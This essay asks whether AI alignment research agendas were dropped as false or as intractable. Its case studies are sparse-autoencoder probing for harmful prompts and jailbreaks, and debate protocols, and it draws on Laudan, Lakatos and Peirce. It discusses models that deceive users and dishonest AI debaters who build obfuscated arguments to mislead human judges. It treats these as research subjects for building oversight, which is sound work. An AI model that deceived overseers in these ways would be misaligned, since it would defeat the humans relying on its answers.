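# Whether a Research Agenda Was Abandoned as False or as Intractable

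## The difference between a false agenda and an intractable one

A research agenda is a set of central ideas, open questions and methods that several projects share over years. Researchers abandon an agenda as false when evidence or proof counts strongly against an idea it depends on. They abandon it as intractable when they no longer think they can succeed with the time, money or people available, whether or not its ideas are true. The difference matters in AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Researchers in that field have dropped several agendas, and newcomers have to decide whether any of them deserves another try.

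Suppose three alignment researchers start an agenda on deception. Their core claim is that the same kind of trace appears in a language model's internal activity every time the model deceives its user. A core claim is one they could not give up without ending up with a different agenda. They plan to find the trace in small models, build a detector for it, and then use the detector on large models. To draw a testable prediction from the core claim, they also need auxiliary assumptions, such as that their labelled examples of deception really are deception and that a detector built on one model will work on larger models in the same family.

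Suppose the agenda could end in two ways. In the first, the team trains a set of models to deceive under controlled conditions, looks for the trace, and finds that half the models deceive without it. The researchers check the labels and the detector, find nothing wrong, and abandon the agenda. In the second, the grant runs out in the third year, before anyone has run that experiment. Two of the researchers take jobs at AI companies, and the third goes back to finish a doctorate.

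From outside, the two endings look the same, because in both cases the papers stop. A student who asks about the idea five years later hears that people tried it and it didn't work, quite possibly from someone who doesn't know which ending happened. That answer is roughly right after the failed experiment but badly misleading after the lapsed grant, because in that case nobody found out whether the trace exists.

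### Four verdicts behind "it didn't work"

The simplest verdict is that the core claim is false. The experiment with the controlled deceivers suggests this, but clean refutations are rare, and a determined defender could still blame one of the auxiliary assumptions. If the claim is false, more money and better staff will not help.

A different problem is that the question was ill-posed, meaning nobody stated it precisely enough for any result to count as an answer. Perhaps the team never settled whether a model "deceives" when it repeats a falsehood from its training data or leaves out an inconvenient fact. Then each time a model turns up without the trace, somebody can reply that it wasn't really deceiving. Such an agenda is still too vague to be false. It needs conceptual work, after which it might well turn out to be false or true.

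The core claim may instead be true but out of reach with present means. For example, the trace may exist, but finding it in a large model would take a hundred times the computing power the team can buy. Cheaper computing or a better instrument can overturn the judgment that an agenda is intractable without anyone changing their mind about the idea.

Larry Laudan, an American philosopher of science, came close to treating these last two problems as one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality*, in work from the 1980s he counted a goal as irrational if present and foreseeable knowledge gives people no way to achieve it or no way to measure progress towards it. But these are separate problems. A team that cannot measure its progress may need a sharper question, whereas a team that can measure it and sees that it will never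 reach its goal needs more resources or a different project.

Finally, the team may have carried out the work badly, for example by using a detector with a bug or collecting too few examples. Onlookers mistake this for falsity more easily than they do any other explanation, because a broken detector gives the same reading as a missing trace.

More than one verdict can also apply to the same agenda. A vague question tends to slow progress, which puts off funders, and a team short of money makes mistakes.

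### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Laudan distinguishes accepting a theory from pursuing it. To accept a theory is to treat it as if it were true, while to pursue it is to develop it, apply it to new cases, and see where it leads. He proposed that scientists should accept the theory with the best overall record of solving problems so far, but pursue the research tradition that is now solving them at the highest rate.

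Suppose one tradition has solved a hundred problems and adds two a year, while a younger rival has solved ten and adds eight. By Laudan's rules, a scientist should accept the older one but work on the younger, which will catch up in fifteen years if both keep their pace. Laudan needed a distinction like this to explain how scientists could rationally move to a new tradition. A new tradition starts with almost no solved problems, and it would never catch up if people worked only on what they already accepted.

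If the older tradition in the same example stops solving new problems, researchers have little reason to keep working on it. It is still the one to accept until the rival overtakes it, because it keeps its hundred solutions. Researchers can therefore leave a theory for good reasons without having learned anything against it.

It is harder to count problems than this suggests, and the rule for pursuit has critics. Von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, raised several objections to it with the dispute over cognitive science in mind. The distinction has been better received than the rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nearly everyone now accepts some version of it, and even philosophers who see no need for a separate "context of pursuit" tend to keep two grades of appraisal. The encyclopedia's entry *Scientific Discovery* describes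 weak evaluations, which give reasons to think a hypothesis is promising, and strong ones, which give reasons to think it is at least approximately true.

The standard example is John Dalton's atomic theory in nineteenth-century chemistry. The theory explained the laws of proportion in which substances combine, and it gave chemists a first way to work out the relative weights of atoms, as *Transforming Atomic Chemistry into an Experimental Science* recounts. In *Theory Pursuit*, Whitt (1990) finds that for most of the century many chemists used the theory without believing it. She quotes Edward Frankland, who could not accept it as true but meant to keep using it "as a useful ladder".

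Her other example is the reverse case, and it is more relevant to abandoned agendas. In the 1880s Jacobus van 't Hoff judged that the kinetic-molecular theory, which explains the heat and pressure of a gas by the motion of its molecules, was not worth pursuing. He compared its results to the return on an investment and decided that it barely yielded the 4% interest then current. The theory is now standard textbook physics. Van 't Hoff may have been right about its yield at the time, but that is a separate question from whether gases consist of moving molecules.

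People use "reject" and "abandon" both for not pursuing a theory and for not accepting it. Barseghyan and Shaw (2017), in *How Can a Taxonomy of Stances Help Clarify Classical Debates*, suggest separate words. The opposite of pursuit is neglect, which means nobody is working on the theory. The opposite of acceptance is unacceptance, and they reserve "rejection" for theories that a community once accepted and then gave up. By that standard, chemists rejected phlogiston, the substance that burning bodies supposedly released, but physicists have never rejected M-theory, a candidate for unifying the versions of string theory, because they never accepted it. Probably few alignment agendas were ever accepted by a whole research community, so most of the abandoned ones are neglected and unaccepted. Calling them rejected implies that somebody found them to be false, which may not have happened.

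Barseghyan and Shaw think that professional philosophers have also confused acceptance with pursuit. Imre Lakatos and Paul Feyerabend argued for years over when scientists should abandon a research programme. On Barseghyan and Shaw's reading, Lakatos was mostly asking which programme to accept and Feyerabend which ones people may pursue, and neither fully noticed the difference. Lakatos held that a scientist may rationally stick with a programme that is losing to a rival, but he also advised journal editors to reject such a scientist's papers and foundations to refuse funding. Anyone who follows that advice stops work on a programme because it is currently judged less acceptable, and so prevents the research that might have changed that judgment.

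### Disputes about truth that were disputes about what to work on

Lichtenstein (2021) argues in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement* that many disputes that seem to be about a theory's success, meaning how well it explains things now, are driven more directly by disagreements about whether it is worth pursuing. He also distinguishes between a theory that has "failed" because it has not succeeded and one that has "failed" because it cannot carry on, like a failed business.

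One of Lichtenstein's cases is sea-floor spreading. In the early 1960s Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews, and independently Lawrence Morley, explained magnetic anomalies around mid-ocean ridges by supposing that new crust forms at the ridge and moves outwards, while the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time. Scientists at Columbia University's Lamont Geological Laboratory objected that some rock and sediment samples collected near the Mid-Atlantic Ridge were too old to fit. Harry Hess, who had proposed the spreading, replied that some of the samples must be mislabelled or misdated. A later retest of one piece of basalt supported him, cutting its age from about 30 million years to 3 million. Lichtenstein thinks everyone could have agreed that the samples were a problem. The two sides differed over whether a model had to explain them immediately or could leave them for later.

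His evidence about Lamont's motives includes the recollection of one of its scientists, James Heirtzler, that the group was "data-oriented" and dealt only in theories with heavy factual support. This recollection calls for some caution, because a scientist whose side lost has reason to remember a difference of method when the group also made a mistake. The case of Barbara McClintock is clearer. She explained odd patterns of colour in maize kernels by proposing that pieces of chromosome can move. Her colleagues had no competing explanation. Most of them were studying other things, often bacteria and the viruses that infect them, where at first nobody could find movable genes. An onlooker could infer very little from their lack of interest about whether she was right.

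Lichtenstein does not claim that the two judgements are independent. Researchers who doubt a theory are less inclined to work on it, and a poor record so far can be a sign of a poor future. Because some teams stop after bad results, a team's decision to stop is some evidence against its ideas. But that decision is about whether to pursue the ideas, and it does not settle whether to accept them.

*The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, by Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer, proposes that it is rational for Y to pursue X if and only if pursuing X sufficiently serves a set of goals Z. By this standard, the three researchers with their detector may be right to stop without having learned anything about the trace. Their goal (Z) might change from understanding deception to having a working tool within two years, or the group (Y) might lose the one member who could do the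 mathematics. Duerr and Fischer (2025) add in *Rationally warranted promise* that between two projects with the same expected gain in knowledge, the one that takes less effort is more worth pursuing. An easier competing project can therefore be enough to end an agenda, again without any new finding about the trace.

### Why alignment invites the confusion

Many alignment researchers want results before AI matches or exceeds human ability across most tasks, and their estimates of when that will happen ("timelines") change quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for the full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months of new evidence. That milestone comes before human-level ability across most tasks, but the revision shows how a changed forecast can leave an agenda without enough time. An agenda that needed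 three more years in the spring of 2026 would have finished before the old date but would miss the new one. Its supporters might reasonably drop it for lack of time, without having changed their minds about its core claim.

Judgements of progress in the field often depend on a deadline. The essay *How hard a problem is alignment* gives a "guesstimate" that the work is 10–20% done and concludes that at the present rate it will not be finished in time. That conclusion could be correct even if every idea now under study is sound.

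Funding for the work also comes from few sources. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of grantmakers whose figures are often best guesses, puts the 2025 AI safety donations of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, at about $400 million, compared with $60 million for Longview Philanthropy and $30 million for the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* compares a dominant funder to a single buyer in a market, while noting that AI safety does have several other funders. The comparison seems fair within limits. If twenty funders of similar size chose independently, an agenda rejected by one could go to another, and rejection by all twenty would be some evidence of the field's opinion. But when one funder supplies most of the money, its decision not to pursue an agenda can be enough to end work on it, and that outcome is easy to mistake for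 the field's considered opinion.

Decisive tests might correct the mistake, but alignment has few of them. Particle physicists had an unusually good one in the search for the Higgs boson. According to Duerr and Fischer, from the 1980s until the discovery in 2012, physicists expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether or not they found the particle. Some alignment agendas concern systems more capable than any that exist, so their supporters cannot yet run the most important experiment. Others consist largely of mathematics and definitions, and can go years without a decisive result. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that worked on the theoretical foundations of alignment, closed research programmes of this second kind.

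Without such tests, people describe the end of an agenda in words that fit any of the four verdicts. *Have we already lost*, an essay from April 2026, lists among the field's disappointments that some of its more ambitious technical research plans "have not paid out". That phrase could describe a plan built on a false idea or a sound plan that needed ten years and was given three.

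## How evidence can refute a research agenda

No experiment tests a core claim in isolation. The three researchers in the earlier example predict that their detector will fire on a larger model's deceptive answers. This prediction depends on their claim that the trace appears every time a model deceives its user, but it also assumes that they have labelled the deceptive answers correctly and that a detector built on small models still works on a larger one. If the detector fails to fire on half of the deceptive answers, the claim or at least one of the two assumptions must be false, but the researchers can't tell which from the result alone.

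Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, argued in 1906 that a physicist can test hypotheses only as a group. When a prediction fails, the physicist learns that at least one hypothesis in the group is wrong, but not which one.

Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, gives an imaginary example. Astronomers at Jodrell Bank, a British radio observatory, track satellites circling a distant radio star and find that their positions contradict the best theory of gravity. The satellites can't be seen, so the astronomers worked out the positions using a theory of radio optics. They could resolve the contradiction equally well by giving up either theory. Nearly every test also relies on an unstated assumption that nothing else is interfering.

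Even a published refutation can be mistaken. In 1815 William Prout suggested that every atomic weight is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chemists later measured chlorine at about 35.5 and counted that against him. In the twentieth century, physicists found that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights near 35 and 37. The chemists had measured correctly but wrongly assumed that a pure element contains atoms of only one weight, which few people had thought to question. Lakatos cites Prout's theory as one that scientists reinstated after its refutation.

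Duhem's logical point leaves room to judge which part is more likely to be wrong. Suppose the deception team gives its core claim a 50% chance of being true and is 90% confident that all its auxiliary assumptions hold. For simplicity, suppose also that the two are independent and that the test fails whenever the claim or any assumption is false. A failed test then lowers the chance that the core claim is true to about 9%. If the team had been only 50% confident in its assumptions, the chance would fall only to 33%. The same failed test is therefore much stronger evidence against the core claim when the team has already checked its labels and its detector.

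### The hard core and its protective belt

Lakatos described how scientists use the freedom that Duhem had pointed out. In his account, every research programme has a hard core of claims that its members have decided not to give up. They keep a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses around it, and when a prediction fails, they change something in the belt. The hard core corresponds roughly to an agenda's core claims, and the belt to its auxiliary assumptions.

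When Uranus strayed from the path predicted by Newton's theory of gravity, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They found that planet, Neptune, in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, some of them supposed there was another planet close to the Sun, but nobody ever found one, and in 1915 Einstein's theory of gravity explained Mercury's orbit without it. Changing the belt by adding a planet was a reasonable response in both cases, but it was correct only for Uranus.

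Lakatos also separates refuting a theory from rejecting it. In his view, Mercury's orbit may have refuted Newton's theory, but scientists rejected the theory only when Einstein offered a better one. He called a programme "degenerating" if it survives only by explaining away its failures.

Defending an agenda's core this way gets harder with each failed test that relies on different assumptions. If the deception team ran a second test with a new kind of detector and new labels, was again 90% confident in its assumptions, and that test also failed, the chance that the core claim is true would fall from 9% to about 1%. The claim could then be true only if the assumptions behind both tests were wrong. This reasoning holds only if the assumptions really are different, since a single mistake that affects both tests will look like two pieces of evidence.

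### Which parts of an alignment agenda can fail

Some AI alignment agendas depend on a factual claim about AI systems, such as the claim about the trace. Duhem's argument applies fully to these agendas, because researchers can only examine a model's internal activity with tools that might be faulty.

Other agendas depend on a conjectured theorem. A theorem states its assumptions, so a counterexample that satisfies all of them refutes it, unless the counterexample contains a mistake. Even a refutation this clear leaves open whether a slightly weaker theorem is true, and whether the mathematics describes real AI systems well enough to matter.

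For many agendas, researchers also promise a method that does some job better than simpler methods do. They can often test this promise by running both methods on the same task, and it can fail even if every factual claim behind the method is true. For example, a tool that perfectly identifies a model's concepts is still a poor choice for catching harmful requests if a simple classifier catches just as many. The result depends on the task and on how much effort researchers put into the simpler method, called the baseline.

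An ill-posed question cannot fail in any of these ways. Lakatos summarises the philosopher Karl Popper's demand that honest thinkers specify precisely the conditions under which they would give up their position. People working on an ill-posed question cannot do this, because they have not settled which results would count against them. They may give up for lack of money or patience, but no experiment can refute their agenda or, for the same reason, really support it.

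### Sparse autoencoders

The recent history of sparse autoencoders includes both an unclear question and a precise test. Sparse autoencoders split a language model's internal activity into features that people can read. They are meant to solve the problem that single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in the space of possible activity and using only a few directions at a time.

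If that is right, the activity at any moment, a list of numbers x, is roughly a sum

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

in which each d is the direction of one feature, each z is how strongly that feature is active, and nearly all the z's are zero. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to rewrite x in this form. In the standard version, researchers train it to make two things small at once: the error in the rebuilt x, and the total size of the z's, which pushes most of them to zero. Early autoencoders found features with meanings such as "Arabic text", and one from Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

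Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on the technique. Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check an autoencoder against, so the team judged its progress by how accurately it could rebuild x with a given number of active features. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) says this measure was hard to interpret. Perfect rebuilding would have been wonderful but was unrealistic, and the team didn't know how low the error had to be or what a lower error would prove. The team thought that in the first six months after the paper that drew it to the subject, it had learned little about whether the autoencoders were working, a question that was close to ill-posed.

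The team then chose a question that could have a negative answer. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a test on Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's openly available models. The task was to tell from the model's internal activity whether a user's prompt had harmful intent. They expected a classifier restricted to a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would pick up the essential concepts and ignore accidental patterns in the training data.

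The baseline was a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in x. The training data for both methods had 4,046 prompts, some of which included jailbreaks, text designed to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. The harder test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. It also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to list synonyms for the key words in a dangerous instruction.

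Smith and colleagues scored each classifier by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Classifiers that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. Those that used about 20 features fitted it and did well on new prompts from the same sources, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected them to outperform the probe.

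The team then checked some of its auxiliary assumptions. The autoencoders had never learned from real chat conversations, which might have been why they missed the relevant features. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the rebuilt version of x. With the original autoencoders, these probes scored 0.048 lower than probes on x itself on unfamiliar prompts, and 0.002 lower on familiar ones. So the autoencoders were losing some of the information that the task needed.

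Even so, Smith and colleagues could not say which part of their reasoning was wrong, an instance of Duhem's problem. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have struggled. The autoencoders might have learned the right concepts badly, or missed some of them. Or they might have captured accidental patterns just as well as real ones, so that using fewer features gave no protection. The researchers guessed that several of these explanations were true.

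A larger study had reached a similar result a month earlier. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 classification tasks to test whether a practitioner who already had five standard methods would gain from adding autoencoder features. They found no consistent gain with scarce data, unbalanced data, wrong labels or unfamiliar test data. One feature, which responded to mentions of living rooms, scored 0.99 on English prompts and 0.64 on the same prompts translated into French.

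Their results also depend heavily on the baseline. The autoencoder classifiers beat the simpler methods on 2.2% of datasets when both looked only at the last piece of text in the prompt. When the autoencoder classifiers could use the whole prompt, they won on 19.6%, but this fell to 8.7% against a baseline that could also use the whole prompt. *Takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* says that promising results repeatedly fooled the researchers until they looked for a stronger baseline, and that they had wanted the autoencoders to win. That makes the negative result more believable. But the two studies are not fully independent, because two of the DeepMind researchers also co-wrote the larger one.

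### The decision to stop and the evidence behind it

Smith and colleagues announced that their team was giving fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority "for the moment". Their evidence was that a specific prediction had failed, other groups had found similar failures in steering models and removing knowledge from them, and convincing successes were rare. They said their own result alone would not have been enough to make them change direction.

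The decision also required a judgement about what else the team could be doing. Smith and colleagues thought the field had invested too much in autoencoders, which no longer looked likely to transform interpretability. They did not think the tools were useless, wanted some work on them to continue, and said they might return if someone made progress on the main flaws. Google DeepMind's December retrospective explains that the technique hadn't seemed useful enough to justify so much investment, and that the team now particularly values work that could produce benefits within two to five years. A team with more staff or more time could have accepted all the March results and continued. In Laudan's terms, the team changed its mind about what to accept and about what to pursue.

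Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, raised the most useful objection, disputing what the test had measured. Marks argued that even if an autoencoder split a model's activity perfectly into human concepts, classifiers built on a few of those concepts might not generalise much better than ordinary probes. On this view, the failed assumption was that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. An autoencoder could be excellent even if that assumption about classification were false.

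Marks seems to be right about the logic. Smith and colleagues themselves wrote that they had become unsure whether even an ideal autoencoder should win this comparison. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied to Marks that the size of the gap still counted against autoencoders. He argued that either the autoencoders had failed to find the concept or harmful intent was not a real concept in the model, and that in both cases they were no help with a task that matters. This is a good argument that autoencoders are a poor tool for the job, but it doesn't make the test evidence about whether their features are real.

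The claim that features can help researchers discover unknown concepts held up better. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the negative results come from tasks in which the researcher already knows the concept, such as detecting mentions of dogs or making a model less sycophantic. In one such study, asking the model to include a concept in its answer worked better than turning up the matching feature. The positive results come from tasks in which the researcher doesn't know the concept, such as finding out what makes people click on a headline. A linear probe is little help there, because the researcher has to choose a concept before training it.

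While preparing the harmful-intent data, the DeepMind team noticed that one of the most predictive autoencoder features responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. The team fixed the data, which probably helped the linear probe as well. Much like Peng and colleagues, Nanda now argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that autoencoders are good for suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but do worse than very simple methods when the concept is known.

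This surviving claim must also be tested against strong baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes could also reveal flaws in a dataset. Marks mentions that when researchers tried to work out a model's hidden goal in one exercise, searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to using autoencoders.

### Results from 2026

The probing tests did not show whether autoencoders find a model's real features. In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four leading autoencoder designs on the resulting data. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in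 the data, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of which were among the most common. The fourth design recovered 43% of the true features.

They also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding key parts at or near their random starting values. If the usual scores measured how well an autoencoder had learned the model's features, these restricted versions should have done much worse than fully trained ones. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and 0.69 against 0.72 on a probing test. They scored slightly higher on a test of editing the model's knowledge, 0.73 against 0.72.

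This is stronger evidence against the claim that autoencoders recover a model's real features than anything from March 2025, because the experiment with artificial data doesn't rely on the assumption that Marks disputed. It does assume that the artificial data resemble real activity. In October 2026, *Beyond SAEs* cautioned that such results depend on particular data distributions and training settings. Korznikov and colleagues also assumed the superposition hypothesis when they built their data, so a failure to recover the features can't count against the hypothesis itself.

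Researchers have kept the hypothesis that a model's activity is a sparse sum of meaningful features, but changed the tool for finding those features. *Beyond SAEs* starts from the finding that autoencoders give inconsistent sets of features, and proposes using sparse coding, a related technique, instead. In Lakatos's terms, the hypothesis is in the hard core, and the autoencoder has turned out to be part of the protective belt. By late 2026 the evidence counts heavily against the promise that autoencoders beat simple methods when the concept is known. It also counts fairly heavily against the claim that current designs recover a model's true features, though nobody has refuted the idea that such features exist.

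### Debate and obfuscated arguments

Researchers working on AI safety via debate ran into a problem that they could define precisely. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this approach in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question in front of a weaker judge, usually a person. If the honest side has the advantage, training AI systems to win debates will also train them to be honest, even about matters the judge could not check alone.

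The original case for debate was partly mathematical. It included a proof that a judge with limited time could use a debate to get correct answers to an enormous class of problems, including many whose full solutions are far too long to read. The proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Nobody expected to build those, but researchers hoped that debaters with good shortcuts would do nearly as well by presenting only the parts of a huge argument that the judge needed to see.

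Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (December 2020) reports on trials in which people played the debaters and the judges. The trials exposed several weaknesses, and the researchers changed the rules to deal with them. In Lakatos's terms, these changes were repairs to the protective belt. One weakness was that dishonest debaters would say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning suited them. The researchers' fix was to save a copy of the AI debater when it makes a statement, so that its opponent can question the copy, which doesn't know what was said later.

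Researchers studying debate as a way to supervise AI had no fix for what they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build a long argument for a false conclusion in which only a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which ones. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A judge who checked a few steps would almost certainly find no mistake.

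Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Mathematicians have fast tests that show a number has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no factors, and supports this by saying that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these statements is false. An honest debater who could always tell which one could use that ability to find the factors, but this is far beyond present computers. They add that this example would not cause trouble in a real debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that look like this.

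Barnes and Christiano were more worried by their physics debates. To defend a wrong answer, a debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends that claim in the same way, and does this repeatedly. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible false claims to prove almost anything. Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying, and found no feature that reliably distinguished them from honest ones. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest opponent can always say that there must be a mistake somewhere.

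They concluded that they had been "overly optimistic" in hoping that debate could verify anything supported by a human-readable argument, however long. This counted against what they had hoped debate could do, but they had not proved that every possible set of rules would fail. They suggested that a judge could still trust an argument short enough to search, or one "robust enough that it is correct unless it has many flaws". Researchers might also identify a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find mistakes.

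### The repair: prover-estimator debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) removed the need for unlimited computing power with protocols in which an honest debater can win using a reasonable amount of computation, even against an opponent who uses exponentially more. But the AI had to be able to write out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this written argument can be impossibly long even when the AI's own reasoning is short. The debaters therefore have to split the question into smaller ones and follow only one branch, which makes obfuscated arguments a problem again.

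*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, proposes a way to deal with them using a protocol that gives the two debaters different jobs. The prover answers the question and breaks its answer into a few smaller claims. The estimator only estimates the probability that each claim is true. The prover then states whether the estimator's previous probability was too high, too low or about right, and earns points if the new probabilities show that it was off in that direction. Next, the prover picks one of the smaller claims to break down, and the process repeats until it reaches a step simple enough for a human to judge. The human's judgement then replaces the estimator's probabilities.

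For example, suppose a dishonest prover offers ten claims, exactly one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is only ten percentage points off. If the prover does the same on the next level, the error shrinks to about one point, and the prover gains almost nothing. In the 2020 debates, the honest side could only say that each step had a small chance of being wrong, which gave the judge no basis for a decision, but in the new protocol that answer is a good move.

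One half of the main theorem is that an honest prover can guarantee an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions, whatever the estimator does, where d is the number of levels in the breakdown and ρ measures how fragile the argument is. An estimator may lie for several rounds, but it must eventually contradict itself or the human judge. Because the stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, the prover's late win outweighs its earlier losses.

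The other half limits a dishonest prover's payoff. For any strategy the prover adopts, some estimator with only moderately more computing power can hold the prover's average payoff to the honest payoff multiplied by the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small error. A prover that is right 60% of the time can therefore get little more than 60% of the honest payoff. So if training reaches the right kind of equilibrium, the prover will almost always answer correctly.

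An honest prover's guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first, provability, is that the prover can answer every smaller question that comes up in its own breakdown. The second, stability, is that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims change the conclusion only slightly. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a sixth of all the studies would have to be worthless before the majority disappeared. This argument has a ρ of 4, where a higher ρ means a more fragile argument. An argument that needs all ten of its supporting claims to be true has a ρ of 10. With three levels, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/256 in the drug example and 1/10,000 for the ten-claim argument. To keep its error small compared with these payoffs, the estimator in the theorem would need to be roughly 1,500 times larger for the ten-claim argument.

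Stability is close to a mathematical version of the robustness that Barnes and Christiano described in 2020, and provability defines a restricted class of arguments of the sort they suggested looking for. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* also uses a version of their prime-number example to explain what the new rules must prevent. Because Barnes and Christiano had written down exactly when debate breaks, later researchers could check a new protocol against those conditions. Those researchers would have had much less to work with if the two had reported only that debate "didn't scale".

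The repair covers less than was originally hoped. According to the summary *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the method needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, because dishonesty still brings no advantage when an argument is unstable. But an honest prover may not be able to win in that case either, and then the protocol gives no reliable answer. That is much better than a confident wrong answer, but it doesn't help someone who has to make a decision. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by short or robust arguments. If they were right, the theorem leaves out many of the cases that matter most. How many it leaves out depends on what real arguments are like, which the theorem can't establish.

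The main theorem in the earlier preprint contained an error, according to the version dated July 2026. Three more researchers found the error, fixed it and joined the paper as authors. The theorem described here is the corrected one.

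## How deadlines, money and recruitment end an agenda

A team can also stop without any failed prediction, because the work no longer seems worth its cost. To represent that judgement, multiply the chance that the core claim is sound by the chance of finishing in time if it is, multiply again by the value of success, and subtract the cost:

worth of continuing = P(sound) × P(finishing in time, if sound) × value − cost

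A hypothetical small team wants a mathematical theory of when a highly capable AI system will let people switch it off. The agenda's core claim is that such a theory exists and would apply to real systems. The team gives this claim a 30% chance of being true, values a finished theory at 100 units, and expects the work to cost 5. These numbers and the others in the table are invented.

| Situation | Chance the claim is sound | Chance of finishing, if sound | Expected value | After cost |
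|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty years left | 0.3 | 0.6 | 18 | 13 |
| Five years left | 0.3 | 0.05 | 1.5 | −3.5 |
| Five years left, with AI labour | 0.3 | 0.4 | 12 | 7 |
| Twenty years left, after failed tests | 0.025 | 0.6 | 1.5 | −3.5 |

When a team has twenty years to finish, the work has an expected value of 18 and is clearly worth doing. If new forecasts leave only five years, the expected value drops to 1.5 and the team stops. If AI systems later do enough of the work to raise the chance of finishing to 40%, the expected value rises to 12 and the team starts again. Throughout, the team puts the probability that the core claim is true at 30%.

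The team in the last row has plenty of time, but its core claim has done badly in tests. It stops at the same expected value as the team that ran out of time. With five years left, even a researcher certain of the core claim would expect just 5 units of value for 5 units of cost. A believer and a sceptic could therefore leave together, and their leaving would be no evidence about which was right.

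### Peirce's economy of research

The American philosopher and scientist Charles Sanders Peirce developed the first model of this kind in an 1879 note on the "economy of research". Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013) explains that he asked how to divide time or effort among several investigations, given the cost of extra precision. Wible's *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research* (1994) suggests that the note may be the earliest work in economics to count as modern science.

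Peirce gives the reasoning without the mathematics in *Economy of Research*. A researcher has limited energy, time and money. As knowledge of a subject grows, each further improvement is worth less and takes more resources, so beyond some point continuing isn't worthwhile. The researcher should start with the study that yields the most for the resources spent, continue until starting a second one would yield as much, and then divide the effort between them. A study can therefore lose its funding because a better one has appeared, or because the easy part is finished.

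In *The Evaluation of Exactitude*, Peirce's example is a survey of the route from San Francisco to the Mission of Dolores. The surveyor had measured one part of the distance at great expense and relied on a driver's guess for the other. Spending much on the first part was useless while the second was so uncertain. An alignment team would make the same mistake if it perfected a proof while having only a vague idea whether its definitions described real AI systems.

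Peirce wrote in *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* (1901) that disproving a single hypothesis often takes several able people their whole working lives. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), he argued that economy should decide which hypotheses to test, because taking one up "commits us to nothing". Likewise, dropping a hypothesis for reasons of economy should not commit anyone to the view that it is false.

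### What the simple calculation leaves out

Nyrup (2017), in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, turns Peirce's idea into a more careful model. Researchers who begin undecided about a hypothesis can end by accepting it, rejecting it, or still being undecided. The expected gain from working on it is

P(true) × [a × P(accept, if true) − b × P(reject, if true)] + P(false) × [c × P(reject, if false) − d × P(accept, if false)]

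Here a and c are the values of reaching the correct verdict, and b and d are the harms of reaching the wrong one. Researchers who end up undecided score zero because they are back where they started. An agenda that lapses for lack of money usually leaves its researchers undecided.

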